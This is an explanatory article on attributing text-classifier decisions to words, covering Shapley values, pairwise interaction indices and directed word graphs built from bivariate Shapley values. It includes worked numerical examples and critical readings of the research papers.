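# Explaining text classifiers with directed graphs of word interactions

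## What a word contributes to a classifier's decision

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a computer model that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of labels. Much of the research on explaining these models uses sentiment classification, in which the model labels a film or restaurant review Positive or Negative. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks. Looking inside a neural network rarely explains its decision, because the decision results from millions of arithmetic steps that do not correspond to reasons a person would give. Researchers therefore often explain a decision from the outside, by giving each word a number for how much it contributed. One family of methods also records how a word's contribution changes when another word is present, and presents the results as a graph with arrows between the words.

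### From text to score

A neural classifier takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network of the same name that became a common starting point for text classifiers. The network has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It represents each token in a text as a list of numbers and revises these lists at each layer. The smaller version has twelve layers. At each layer, a token's new numbers depend on the other tokens in the text, both before and after it.

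An extra marker token stands at the front of every text, and classification uses only the marker's final list of numbers. An output layer computes one score per label from that list, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Such a model is trained in two rounds. BERT first learned to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles (pretraining), and it then learns a particular set of labels from labeled examples (fine-tuning).

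Because of this design, "funny" has no fixed weight in the decision. Its effect on the final probability depends on the words around it, because the network mixes their numbers at every layer. This mixing helps the network handle language well, but it also makes the decision awkward to explain word by word.

### Taking words out

To find out how much the word "not" contributed to a classifier's decision to label a review Negative, one can remove the word, run the classifier again and see how far the probability of Negative falls. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods are variations on this procedure, and named them removal-based explanations. Each method specifies how to remove words, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize the results, usually as a score for each word. Covert and colleagues connect this approach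 to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect.

A classifier has no built-in way to represent a missing word. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) therefore stress in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that presence and absence must be defined before any counting can start. The simplest option is to replace the word with a neutral placeholder. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) give the examples of a list of zeros in place of the token's numbers and the padding token, which software uses to bring texts to the same length. Other replacements can change the results, but a placeholder is enough for the definitions.

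N is the set of all n tokens in a text, and S is any subset of N. The value function v(S) is the classifier's score for its predicted class when only the tokens in S remain, minus its score for that class when no tokens remain, so v(∅) = 0. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) define it this way for text in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, using the probability of the predicted label as the score. If the classifier has called a review Negative, a positive v(S) means that the tokens in S push it towards Negative.

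The smallest useful example is the two-word review "not funny", in which each word is one token. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short. When both words are replaced with placeholders, let the probability of Negative be 0.5, so that neither class is more likely.

| Words kept | Probability of Negative | v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "funny" | 0.1 | −0.4 |
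| "not" and "funny" | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The word "not" on its own moves the classifier slightly towards Negative, perhaps because it is common in complaints. "Funny" on its own is praise, but together the two words make a complaint, and the classifier predicts Negative with a probability of 0.9.

How much "funny" contributes to that prediction depends on its context, the set of other tokens present when we measure it. Adding "funny" to an empty context takes v from 0 to −0.4. Adding it to a context that contains "not" takes v from 0.1 to 0.4, a rise of 0.3. Each change is a marginal contribution, defined for a token i and a context S that does not include it as v(S with i) − v(S). The marginal contribution of "not" is 0.1 in the empty context and 0.8 when "funny" is present.

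The remaining choice is how to condense these figures into one score per word. Some methods only measure the effect of removing each word from the full text. That would give "not" a score of 0.8 and "funny" a score of 0.3, which add up to 1.1 instead of the 0.4 to be explained. Others measure each word alone, which gives "not" 0.1 and "funny" −0.4. Those scores add up to −0.3, so together they point to Positive, the label that the classifier did not predict.

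### Averaging over orders of arrival

The Shapley value removes this mismatch by averaging over contexts. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players create and divide gains. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees choose to work. The company must decide how much of the profit to credit to each employee. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in the early 1950s, and *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives it in a form that is easy to calculate with. If the players join in a random order, with all orders equally likely, a player's value is the expected rise in v when that player joins the ones who came earlier.

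With tokens as the players, "not funny" has two orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "funny" adds | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not", then "funny" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| "funny", then "not" | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.4 |

The order of arrival is the order in which words replace placeholders. Changing it doesn't move any word within the sentence, so "not" stays in front of "funny".

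The Shapley values, 0.45 and −0.05, sum to 0.4, the value of the full text, v(N). They always sum to v(N) because, in any one order, adding the words one at a time changes the value from v(none), which is zero, to v(N). The changes in each order therefore sum to v(N), and so do their averages across orders.

For a text of any length, the Shapley value φ(i) of token i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

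where the sum runs over every context S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the tokens in S arrive before i: they can arrive in |S|! different sequences, and the tokens after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. With two tokens both weights are 1/2, which gives the averages in the table.

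In a longer text, such as a review of six tokens, each token has 32 possible contexts. Each context size, from zero to five other tokens, has a total weight of 1/6, split equally among the contexts of that size. The empty context and the context with all five other tokens have a weight of 1/6 each, while the five contexts with a single other token have 1/30 each. A word's effect in isolation therefore counts as much as its effect in the full review.

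Shapley notes that this is the only rule that meets a few simple requirements, including that the shares add up to the total and that players in interchangeable positions receive the same amount. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee drew on such uniqueness results to bring six earlier explanation methods under one definition and propose a Shapley-based score, SHAP, as their common standard. SHAP has become one of the most widely used ways of explaining single predictions. The requirements are attractive for dividing a profit, but they do not by themselves establish that averaging over versions of a text with anywhere from none to all of the other words blanked out is the best way to explain a decision about the complete text.

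### What the two scores leave out

The score of −0.05 for "funny" is the average of two sizeable marginal contributions, −0.4 and 0.3. "Funny" lowers the probability of Negative by 0.4 when it stands alone and raises it by 0.3 after "not", so removing it from the text would cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Anyone who saw only the scores 0.45 and −0.05 would miss this and conclude that "not" was responsible for the decision and that "funny" hardly mattered.

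A second, imaginary classifier shows the loss more clearly. Suppose "not" adds 0.45 in every context and "funny" always subtracts 0.05. On the full text v is again 0.4, and the Shapley values are again 0.45 and −0.05. But this classifier only adds up one fixed weight per word, so it would treat "funny" as very faint praise whether or not "not" came before it. Shapley values can't distinguish it from the first classifier, which reverses the effect of "funny" when "not" is present, roughly as negation requires.

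Shapley values discard more information as texts get longer. A six-token text has 63 non-empty selections of tokens, each with its own value of v, and the Shapley values reduce these to six numbers. Jumelet and Zuidema object to single-word scores in general because a large score may come from the word itself or from its interaction with neighbouring words, and the score doesn't separate the two. Lu and colleagues give an example from a real film review that a classifier labelled Negative, in which "funny" has a negative score of its own but the pair "not" and "funny" has a positive one.

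The mixed difference measures how far the joint effect of two words departs from the sum of their separate effects, and it doesn't distinguish between the two words. Alternatively, one can measure what each word contributes given the other. This gives two values per pair, one for each direction, which a graph can show as arrows.

A directed word graph has a node for each token and an arrow with a number for each ordered pair of tokens. The number on the arrow j→i describes what token i contributes when token j is present.

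The arrow not→funny represents what "funny" contributes when "not" is present, and funny→not represents what "not" contributes when "funny" is present. In the example, these marginal contributions are 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. The arrows don't describe grammar, so funny→not does not mean that "funny" modifies "not" in the sentence. The number on an arrow could be the marginal contribution itself, its average over many contexts, or how much the first word changes it. These choices can give very different graphs of the same decision.

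### The classifiers in the studies

The studies that introduced these graphs used classifiers that are small by current standards. In *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) used a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on film reviews from IMDB. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, on film reviews averaging about 19 words and on longer reviews from Yelp. Their four classifiers labelled between 91% and 97% of the test reviews correctly. In the replication study that produced RoBERTa, *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had received far too little training and that the better-trained version could match or beat BERT's successors.

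Since then much classification has moved to large language models, which need no fine-tuning. The user gives the model the text and a description of the labels, and asks for an answer. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such models with fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers in English and several South Slavic languages. Seven of the nine did about as well as the fine-tuned classifier or better on the sentiment of parliamentary speeches. The fine-tuned classifiers did better than most of the nine on topic and genre, and were much faster and cheaper to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned models reduced cost and response time by a factor of ten to a hundred, with competitive and often better accuracy. BERT-type classifiers are thus still a practical choice,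 particularly for labelling text in bulk, and results about them are still relevant.

The definitions also apply to a prompted model if one can obtain its probability for the chosen label, because v(S) requires only a score and some way of blanking out words, and doesn't depend on the network's design. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, computed directed influences between words in prompts to Gemma 3, an instruction-following language model, though they describe that part of their work as a qualitative look at a few prompts. Whether patterns found in a version of BERT with 110 million parameters also hold in much larger models would still have to be tested.

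## Interaction as a symmetric quantity

The mixed difference puts a number on the interaction between two words, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. For tokens i and j, and a context T that contains neither of them, it is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

For "not funny", with an empty context, this gives 0.4 − 0.1 − (−0.4) + 0 = 0.7. A mixed difference of zero means i contributes the same amount in T whether or not j is present.

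### The same change in both directions

There are two ways to pair off the four terms:

- How much j changes i's contribution: [v(T with i and j) − v(T with j)] − [v(T with i) − v(T)]
- How much i changes j's contribution: [v(T with i and j) − v(T with i)] − [v(T with j) − v(T)]

Removing the brackets leaves the same four terms with the same signs, so the two changes are equal. Adding "not" raises the contribution of "funny" from −0.4 to 0.3, and adding "funny" raises the contribution of "not" from 0.1 to 0.8, so both changes are 0.7. This equality holds for any classifier, pair of words and fixed context, however one blanks out the missing words. It also holds for averages over contexts, provided each context has the same weight in both directions.

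The two words' contributions can still differ. Alone, "funny" contributes −0.4 and "not" contributes 0.1. When the other word is present, the interaction adds 0.7 to each contribution, giving 0.3 for "funny" and 0.8 for "not", so the gap remains 0.5. What i contributes when j is present therefore generally differs from what j contributes when i is present, but within a fixed context each word changes the other's contribution by the same amount.

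### Synergy, negation and redundancy

The sign of the mixed difference shows what kind of interaction a pair has, if one reads it alongside the effects of the single words. These three invented reviews all get the label Negative, and v measures the push towards that label:

| Pair | First word alone | Second word alone | Both | Mixed difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "falls", "flat" (synergy) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.25 |
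| "not", "funny" (negation) | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | +0.7 |
| "bad", "awful" (redundancy) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

"Falls" and "flat" are each nearly neutral but together make a complaint, so their mixed difference is positive. In the negation case the mixed difference is also positive, but it opposes the effect of "funny" and is large enough to reverse it. A positive sign alone therefore can't distinguish synergy from negation. "Bad" and "awful" have effects of the same sign, and their mixed difference has the opposite sign because once one word is present, the other adds nothing.

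Some redundancy comes from the scale on which the score is measured. A probability cannot exceed 1, so two words that each raise it from 0.5 to 0.9 cannot add their full effects. Suppose the classifier treats the two words as independent evidence and multiplies the odds of Negative by nine for each. The probability with both words is then about 0.99, and the mixed difference is about −0.31. The same classifier shows no interaction when the score is measured in log-odds. A negative value between two strong words is therefore weak evidence that the classifier treats them as synonyms, unless the score has room to rise.

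### Two ways to average over contexts

In a review of six tokens, each pair has 16 contexts and so 16 mixed differences, which need not agree. The Shapley interaction index, which game theorists developed before anyone applied it to classifiers, condenses them into one number. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an alternative. Both are weighted sums of the mixed difference over all contexts, and the weight depends only on t, the number of tokens in the context:

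- Shapley interaction index: t! × (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!
- Shapley–Taylor index: 2 × t! × (n − t − 1)! / n!

Each weighting corresponds to a story about orders of arrival. For the Shapley interaction index, one glues i and j into a single player, shuffles the players, and takes the mixed difference in the context of whatever arrived before the glued pair. For the Shapley–Taylor index, i and j stay separate and the context consists of the tokens that arrived before both of them. The earlier of two players tends to arrive early, so these contexts tend to be small. For six tokens, the total weight on contexts of each size is:

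| Other tokens present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The first index gives equal weight to the pair in isolation and the pair with the rest of the review present. The second gives five times as much weight to the pair in isolation, although the classifier labelled the complete review.

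The Shapley interaction index of i and j equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. It averages how much j changes i's contribution, and swapping i and j leaves it unchanged. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that it is the only index that satisfies this recursive requirement together with three standard ones, but its values do not add up to the score of the text. Dhamdhere and colleagues dropped the recursive requirement so that the values would add up to the score. They assign each word its value in isolation and each pair its index, so the total for "not funny" is 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.4.

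Baniecki and colleagues proved that this scheme also splits a word's ordinary Shapley value into the word's value in isolation plus half the index of every pair it belongs to. This gives the same scores as before, 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05 for "funny". The equal split is a convention that follows from the symmetry. Nothing in the classifier's behaviour shows that each word is responsible for half of an interaction.

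The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index can give different values for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for Negative when at least two of three harsh words are present, and 0 otherwise. For any two of the words, the mixed difference is 1 when the third is absent, because both are needed to change the output. It is −1 when the third is present, because either word is then enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 and the Shapley–Taylor index to 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues count the zero as a defect, since this classifier depends only on combinations of words. Their complaint is fair, but neither value shows that the interaction changes sign.

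They also applied their index to a convolutional network, an older design that detects short patterns of words, on a hundred film reviews. In one sentence promising that fans of detective stories "won't be disappointed", the negated pair accounted for 0.778 of the total change in score. More surprisingly, in a review that opens with "A crisp psychological drama", "A" had almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with "crisp" made up 0.48 of the change, apparently because the network gave more weight to an adjective at the start of a review. These examples were picked for interest, so they illustrate what the index can reveal but don't show how often such patterns occur.

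Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write a family of indices in this form that differ in how they weight contexts. One is the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all contexts equally. Every pairwise index in the family is symmetric because it averages the same mixed difference.

### Separating detection from scoring

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, argue that the mixed difference is good for finding interactions but confusing when reported to readers. Their example is "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", scored so that higher means more positive. "Bad" and "awful" each lower the score, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their mixed difference is positive. A reader who sees a positive number next to "bad, awful" may conclude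 that the classifier treats the pair as positive.

Their method, Archipelago, therefore works in two steps. The detection step computes the mixed difference of every pair in just two contexts, one with all other words present and one with them all blanked out, then squares the two results and averages them. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as interacting, and overlapping pairs merge, so if "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "good", the three words form one group. The scoring step then gives each group its value in isolation, written v(group) here.

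For "not funny" both contexts are empty, so detection yields 0.7² = 0.49 and the group's score is 0.4. In the three-word classifier above, squaring turns 1 and −1 into 1 and 1, so Archipelago detects the interaction that the Shapley interaction index averages to zero. However, squaring also discards the sign, which distinguishes synergy from redundancy.

Using only two contexts keeps the number of classifier runs proportional to the square of the text's length, but the method can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other words are present and others absent. Tsang and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because a blank carries no meaning for words to interact with. They tested detection on four artificial functions with known interactions. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four, while the Shapley interaction index scored between 0.50 and 0.51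 on three of them, where random guessing scores 0.5. However, the functions favoured Archipelago, because their interactions suit the contexts it checks.

### A contribution to a contribution

The methods so far remove words outright. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, fades them in. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from a neutral input to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each part of the input along the way. The result is a contribution for each word. That contribution is itself a number that depends on the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again and ask how much word j contributed to the contribution of word i. For two different inputs i and j the answer is

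Γ(i,j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

where f is the classifier's score, x is the real input, x′ is the neutral one, and the second derivative is evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′).

The second derivative takes the place of the mixed difference and measures how the effect of one input changes as the other changes. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation does not matter, so Γ(i,j) = Γ(j,i), even though this description sounds directional.

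In the "not funny" example, let x and y be the degrees, from 0 to 1, to which "not" and "funny" are present, and let the score be 0.1x − 0.4y + 0.7xy. This formula reproduces all four values of v. Integrated gradients gives "not" a contribution of 0.1x + 0.35xy, or 0.45 for the full text. Applying the method again to this 0.45 attributes 0.175 to "funny" and the remaining 0.275 to "not". Starting from the contribution of "funny" instead attributes 0.175 to "not" and −0.225 to "funny".

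The two cross terms add up to 0.35, half of the 0.7 interaction. The other half has gone into the terms that should describe each word by itself, since the term for "not" is 0.275, well above the 0.1 it scores alone. Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage and show that it affects any method that applies an attribution rule to its own output in this way. Another limitation is that networks built from ReLU units, a common type, are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues avoid this by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the explanation.

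They used pairwise scores to compare two classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". They also found that several negative adjectives describing one noun interact positively, which is another case of redundancy because each additional adjective has less effect.

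### Scores for phrases and groups

Another line of work scores phrases instead of pairs. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and splits it where the Shapley interaction index between the two sides is weakest. It then splits the pieces in the same way until only single words remain. To save time, it computes each index from neighbouring pieces only. HEDGE scores each piece by how firmly the classifier would assign the predicted label given that piece alone. For "a waste of good performance", labelled Negative, the highest-scoring piece was "waste of good", so a reader can see that the surrounding words outweigh "good".

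Jin and colleagues proposed Sampling and Occlusion in 2019 to measure a phrase's importance independently of its surroundings. The method replaces neighbouring words with sampled alternatives, blanks out the phrase in each version, and averages the changes in score. In *Integrated Directional Gradients*, Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) use gradients to score groups of words. They chose requirements suited to the value of a group, whereas earlier methods had extended requirements meant for dividing credit among individuals. Despite its name, their method does not produce arrows between words.

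HEDGE can only form phrases from adjacent words, which is a problem when "not" is far from the word it negates. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, call this restriction the connecting rule and build hierarchies without it. But *PE* (2024), which presents a faster way to build hierarchies, describes their step-by-step search as time-consuming.

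A group score gives little information about the members of the group. "Not funny" has a value of 0.4 both in the running example and in the imaginary classifier that only adds up fixed weights, where the mixed difference is zero. A hierarchy helps because it shows the single words beside the phrase, which makes a reversal visible, but it doesn't show what each word contributes once the other is there.

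### Metaphors as a test case

Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to much larger models in *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One sentence in each pair contained a metaphor, such as "The news inflamed your temper", which linguists analyse as describing a target domain (emotions) in terms of a source domain (fire). They asked whether naming the two domains helps a language model judge the pair.

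The team took 1,500 sentence pairs, split evenly between the two labels, from FLUTE, a collection that also supplies a written explanation for every label. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B each generated the domains under three prompts, giving six versions. Two people with a background in metaphor research rated 200 examples from each version, and the team kept the version on which the raters agreed most. Even for that version, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the domain labels are rather uncertain.

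Five models, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, then judged the pairs, either with no worked examples or with ten. The prompt always contained the two sentences, and the researchers added every possible combination of source domain, target domain and explanation. These three additions are the players in the game, and the value of a combination is the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, over the dataset. Mistral-7B without worked examples gave these results:

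| Added to the two sentences | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.632 |
| source domain | 0.547 |
| target domain | 0.681 |
| explanation | 0.839 |
| source and target domains | 0.643 |
| source domain and explanation | 0.803 |
| target domain and explanation | 0.833 |
| all three | 0.845 |

Without the explanation, the mixed difference of the two domains is 0.643 − 0.547 − 0.681 + 0.632 = 0.047, a small synergy. With the explanation, it is 0.048, so the choice of weighting hardly matters here. The mixed difference of the target domain and the explanation, without the source domain, is −0.055. Sengupta and colleagues interpret such negative values as redundant information. The two domains together scored lower than the target domain alone despite their synergy, so synergy does not mean that a combination is worth using.

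In seven of the ten combinations of model and prompting style, the best-scoring prompt included at least one domain, and the paper concludes from this that conceptual metaphors often help. All seven prompts also contained the explanation. Adding a single domain without the explanation lowered F1 in 19 of 20 comparisons. The paper states that the explanation improved scores in every setting, but in its own results the explanation alone lowered F1 in six of the ten. There is therefore little evidence that the domains are useful in themselves.

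The team also explained individual decisions by the two smallest models, splitting each sentence pair into at most nine phrases and adding the domains and the explanation as further components. An example with twelve components requires 4,096 runs, and about 172 examples took roughly 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. In two correctly judged examples, including "The faculty meeting was a war", the individual components favored the wrong label but their interactions favored the right one. Sengupta and colleagues see this as a sign of reasoning that resembles how people interpret metaphor. Two examples are too few to establish that, particularly when the input includes an explanation written to justify the correct answer.

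### The argument that one number per pair is not enough

Lu et al. and Masoomi et al. argue that symmetric scores are inadequate for explaining such decisions. Their first premise is that single-word scores miss how words combine, but this is equally a reason to use the symmetric indices.

Lu and colleagues also assume that words often affect each other unequally. They infer from the reversal in "not funny" that "not" and "funny" influence each other differently, and they expect the arrow funny→not to be stronger. They similarly claim that in "very funny", "very" depends heavily on "funny" but barely changes what "funny" contributes.

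Masoomi and colleagues support the premise with a review classified by their recurrent network, "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". Judging by the Shapley values, "surprisingly" seems to push strongly towards Positive. Their directed graph has no arrow worst→surprisingly, so "surprisingly" contributes nothing when "worst" is present. The opposite arrow exists, so "worst" still counts when "surprisingly" is present. One word can therefore make another redundant without the reverse being true. Both arrows are missing between "awful" and "worst", and Masoomi and colleagues call such words interchangeable.

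A third premise is that readers need this information. Someone who saw only the Shapley values would think "surprisingly" was strong evidence of praise, even though it has no influence when "worst" is present. Lu and colleagues also describe an ideal in which an important word keeps its influence whatever other words are present, and those words lose theirs when it appears. This is a standard for how the arrows should look, and a classifier need not meet it.

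A symmetric measure gives each pair of words a single number, which cannot show that a relation holds in only one direction. An adequate explanation therefore needs two numbers per pair, one for each direction, which a directed graph can display. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) makes the same argument with the words "plot", "fun" and "confusing", and objects that symmetric methods assume each word has an equal share in an interaction.

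Whether the second premise holds depends on what "influence" means. If it means what a word contributes when the other is present, the premise is true of some pairs, such as "not funny", where the contributions are 0.3 and 0.8. In a real case from the metaphor study, the contributions have opposite signs. For Mistral-7B, adding the target domain raised F1 by 0.096 when the source domain was already present, while adding the source domain lowered it by 0.038 when the target domain was already present. If influence means how much one word changes the other's contribution, the two figures are always equal within a fixed context, whatever the words or classifier. Both are 0.7 for "not funny" and 0.047 for the metaphor case. Masoomi and colleagues describe their example in terms of what a word still contributes, which is the first meaning. Lu and colleagues' wording fits both meanings, since they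 write of the influence of "not" on "funny" and also of what "funny" contributes in the presence of "not".

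## What a word adds when another word is already there

The bivariate Shapley value measures what one word contributes in contexts that already contain another. Masoomi and colleagues presented it in April 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For two tokens i and j, they compute E(i|j), the part of i's Shapley value that comes from contexts containing j, and put this number on the arrow j→i.

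### A game that is worth nothing without j

The definition starts from a restricted version of the game. One picks a token j and sets the value of every selection of tokens that leaves j out to zero:

v_j(S) = v(S) if S contains j, and 0 otherwise.

E(i|j) is the ordinary Shapley value of i in this restricted game. For "not funny" the two restricted games are:

| Words kept | v | v given "not" | v given "funny" |
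| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "funny" | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| "not" and "funny" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the game that requires "not", "funny" adds nothing if it arrives first, because the value is zero until "not" is there. If it arrives second, it raises the value from 0.1 to 0.4. The weight of the arrow not→funny is the average of these two contributions, 0 and 0.3, so E(funny|not) = 0.15. In the game that requires "funny", "not" adds nothing if it arrives first and 0.8 if it arrives second, so the weight of the arrow funny→not is E(not|funny) = 0.40.

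The same thing happens in longer texts. Whenever i arrives before j, the restricted game is worth zero both before and after i's arrival, and that order contributes nothing. Only the contexts containing j remain, and they keep their usual Shapley weights:

E(i|j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every context S that contains j and leaves out i.

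Token j comes before i in half of all orders, so these weights add up to 1/2. E(i|j) is therefore half of i's average contribution in those orders, which is why "funny" gets 0.15 although it adds 0.3 after "not". The rest of the Shapley value comes from the other half of the orders. For "funny" that remainder is −0.20, which brings its Shapley value to −0.05. For "not", E(i|j) is 0.40 and the remainder is 0.05. Splitting the score this way fixes one fault of single-word scores, because it shows the two sizeable effects of opposite sign behind the −0.05.

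The contexts that count towards E(i|j) also tend to be large, because i must arrive after j and so tends to arrive late, when much of the text is in place. In a review of six tokens, the context in which j is the only other word gets 1/15 of the total weight, and the context with all five other words gets 1/3. These are the Shapley–Taylor weights in reverse order. Giving more weight to large contexts is arguably an advantage when explaining a decision about a complete review.

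### From the scores to a graph

Repeating the calculation for every j gives a square matrix with one column per restricted game:

| | Given "not" | Given "funny" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not" | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "funny" | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each column divides the value of the full text among the words, so its entries add up to that value. Baniecki and colleagues point out that the entries for a word therefore do not add up to its own Shapley value, so the arrows into "funny" do not break down its score.

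The diagonal entries are hard to interpret. In its own restricted game, "not" gets credit for value the other words have already contributed, because that value counts only once "not" is present. The graph doesn't need these entries, since Masoomi and colleagues draw arrows only between different words. They also define v as the classifier's probability without subtracting its probability for the blank text, a choice that changes the diagonal entries but none of the arrows.

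The restricted game is presented as a general recipe for turning almost any removal-based explanation into a directed one. The definition allows this, but some of the resulting graphs would be useless. If the underlying method scores a word by removing it from the full text, all arrows into a word i have the same weight, because the full text contains every possible source word j. If the method instead scores each word alone, every arrow has a weight of zero, because the restricted game has a value of zero when i is the only word present. The recipe needs a method that scores words in intermediate contexts, as the Shapley value does.

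An appendix to the paper extends the method to more than one required word. The game's value is zero unless all the required words are present, so the method can measure what "funny" adds when both "not" and "very" are there. These results no longer fit in a graph whose arrows connect single words.

### Reading the arrows of one review

Masoomi and colleagues' main illustration is the review discussed earlier, "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". Their recurrent network, which labelled 88.1% of the test reviews correctly, predicted Negative. The graph has these arrows between the three influential words:

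| Arrow | Drawn? | Interpretation in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| worst→surprisingly | no | "surprisingly" has no influence once "worst" is present |
| awful→surprisingly | no | "awful" also cancels the influence of "surprisingly" |
| surprisingly→worst, surprisingly→awful | yes | both harsh words still count when "surprisingly" is present |
| worst→awful, awful→worst | no | each harsh word makes the other redundant, so they are interchangeable |

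"The" and "movie" have Shapley values of zero. No arrows point to them, which Masoomi and colleagues take as a sign that they don't matter, but arrows run from them to all three influential words. "Awful" and "worst" have arrows coming in and none going out. The researchers take this to mean that every other word loses its influence when one of these two is present, and that they are the most influential words in the review.

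The missing arrows help explain why the Shapley value of "surprisingly" points towards Positive. If the word adds nothing whenever "worst" or "awful" is present, its entire Shapley value must come from the third of orders in which it is added before both of them. In those orders, once it is added, the network's input contains at most "The movie is the", a gap, and "surprisingly". The single-word score therefore describes versions of the review without either harsh word, and it is misleading about the full review. Masoomi and colleagues are right that the graph corrects this.

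However, a missing arrow does not prove that a word had no effect, because a weighted sum can be zero even when its terms are not. In a text with only "worst", "awful" and "surprisingly", the context with "worst" alone has a weight of 1/6 in E(surprisingly|worst), and the context with both "worst" and "awful" has a weight of 1/3. If "surprisingly" lowered the score by 0.2 in the first context and raised it by 0.1 in the second, the sum would be zero and the arrow would disappear, although the word mattered in both. Masoomi and colleagues rule this out in one of their proofs by assuming that adding a word never lowers v. Their own example breaks that assumption, since "surprisingly" has a negative Shapley value. Exact cancellation should be rare in practice, but partial cancellation can make an arrow too light to reflect the word's effects in individual contexts.

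The ceiling on probabilities could also explain the missing arrows between "worst" and "awful", without any appeal to shared meaning. If either word alone takes the probability of Negative almost to 1, no other word can raise it much, and all outgoing arrows disappear together, as they do in this graph. It is fair to call the words interchangeable in their effect on this score, but that doesn't show that the network has learned they are near-synonyms.

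### Where the asymmetry comes from

Masoomi and colleagues treat the two different numbers for a pair of words, i and j, as evidence that i may influence j differently from how j influences i. Readers can check this by subtracting one arrow's number from the other's. This derivation is not from their paper, but it uses only their published formula.

Let T be a context that contains neither i nor j, and let t be its size. The contexts that count towards E(i|j) are exactly the sets "T with j", and those for E(j|i) are the sets "T with i". Both have t + 1 tokens, so they have the same weight, w(t) = (t + 1)! × (n − t − 2)! / n!. This gives

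E(i|j) = Σ w(t) × [ v(T with i and j) − v(T with j) ]

E(j|i) = Σ w(t) × [ v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) ]

and, after subtracting,

E(i|j) − E(j|i) = Σ w(t) × [ v(T with i) − v(T with j) ].

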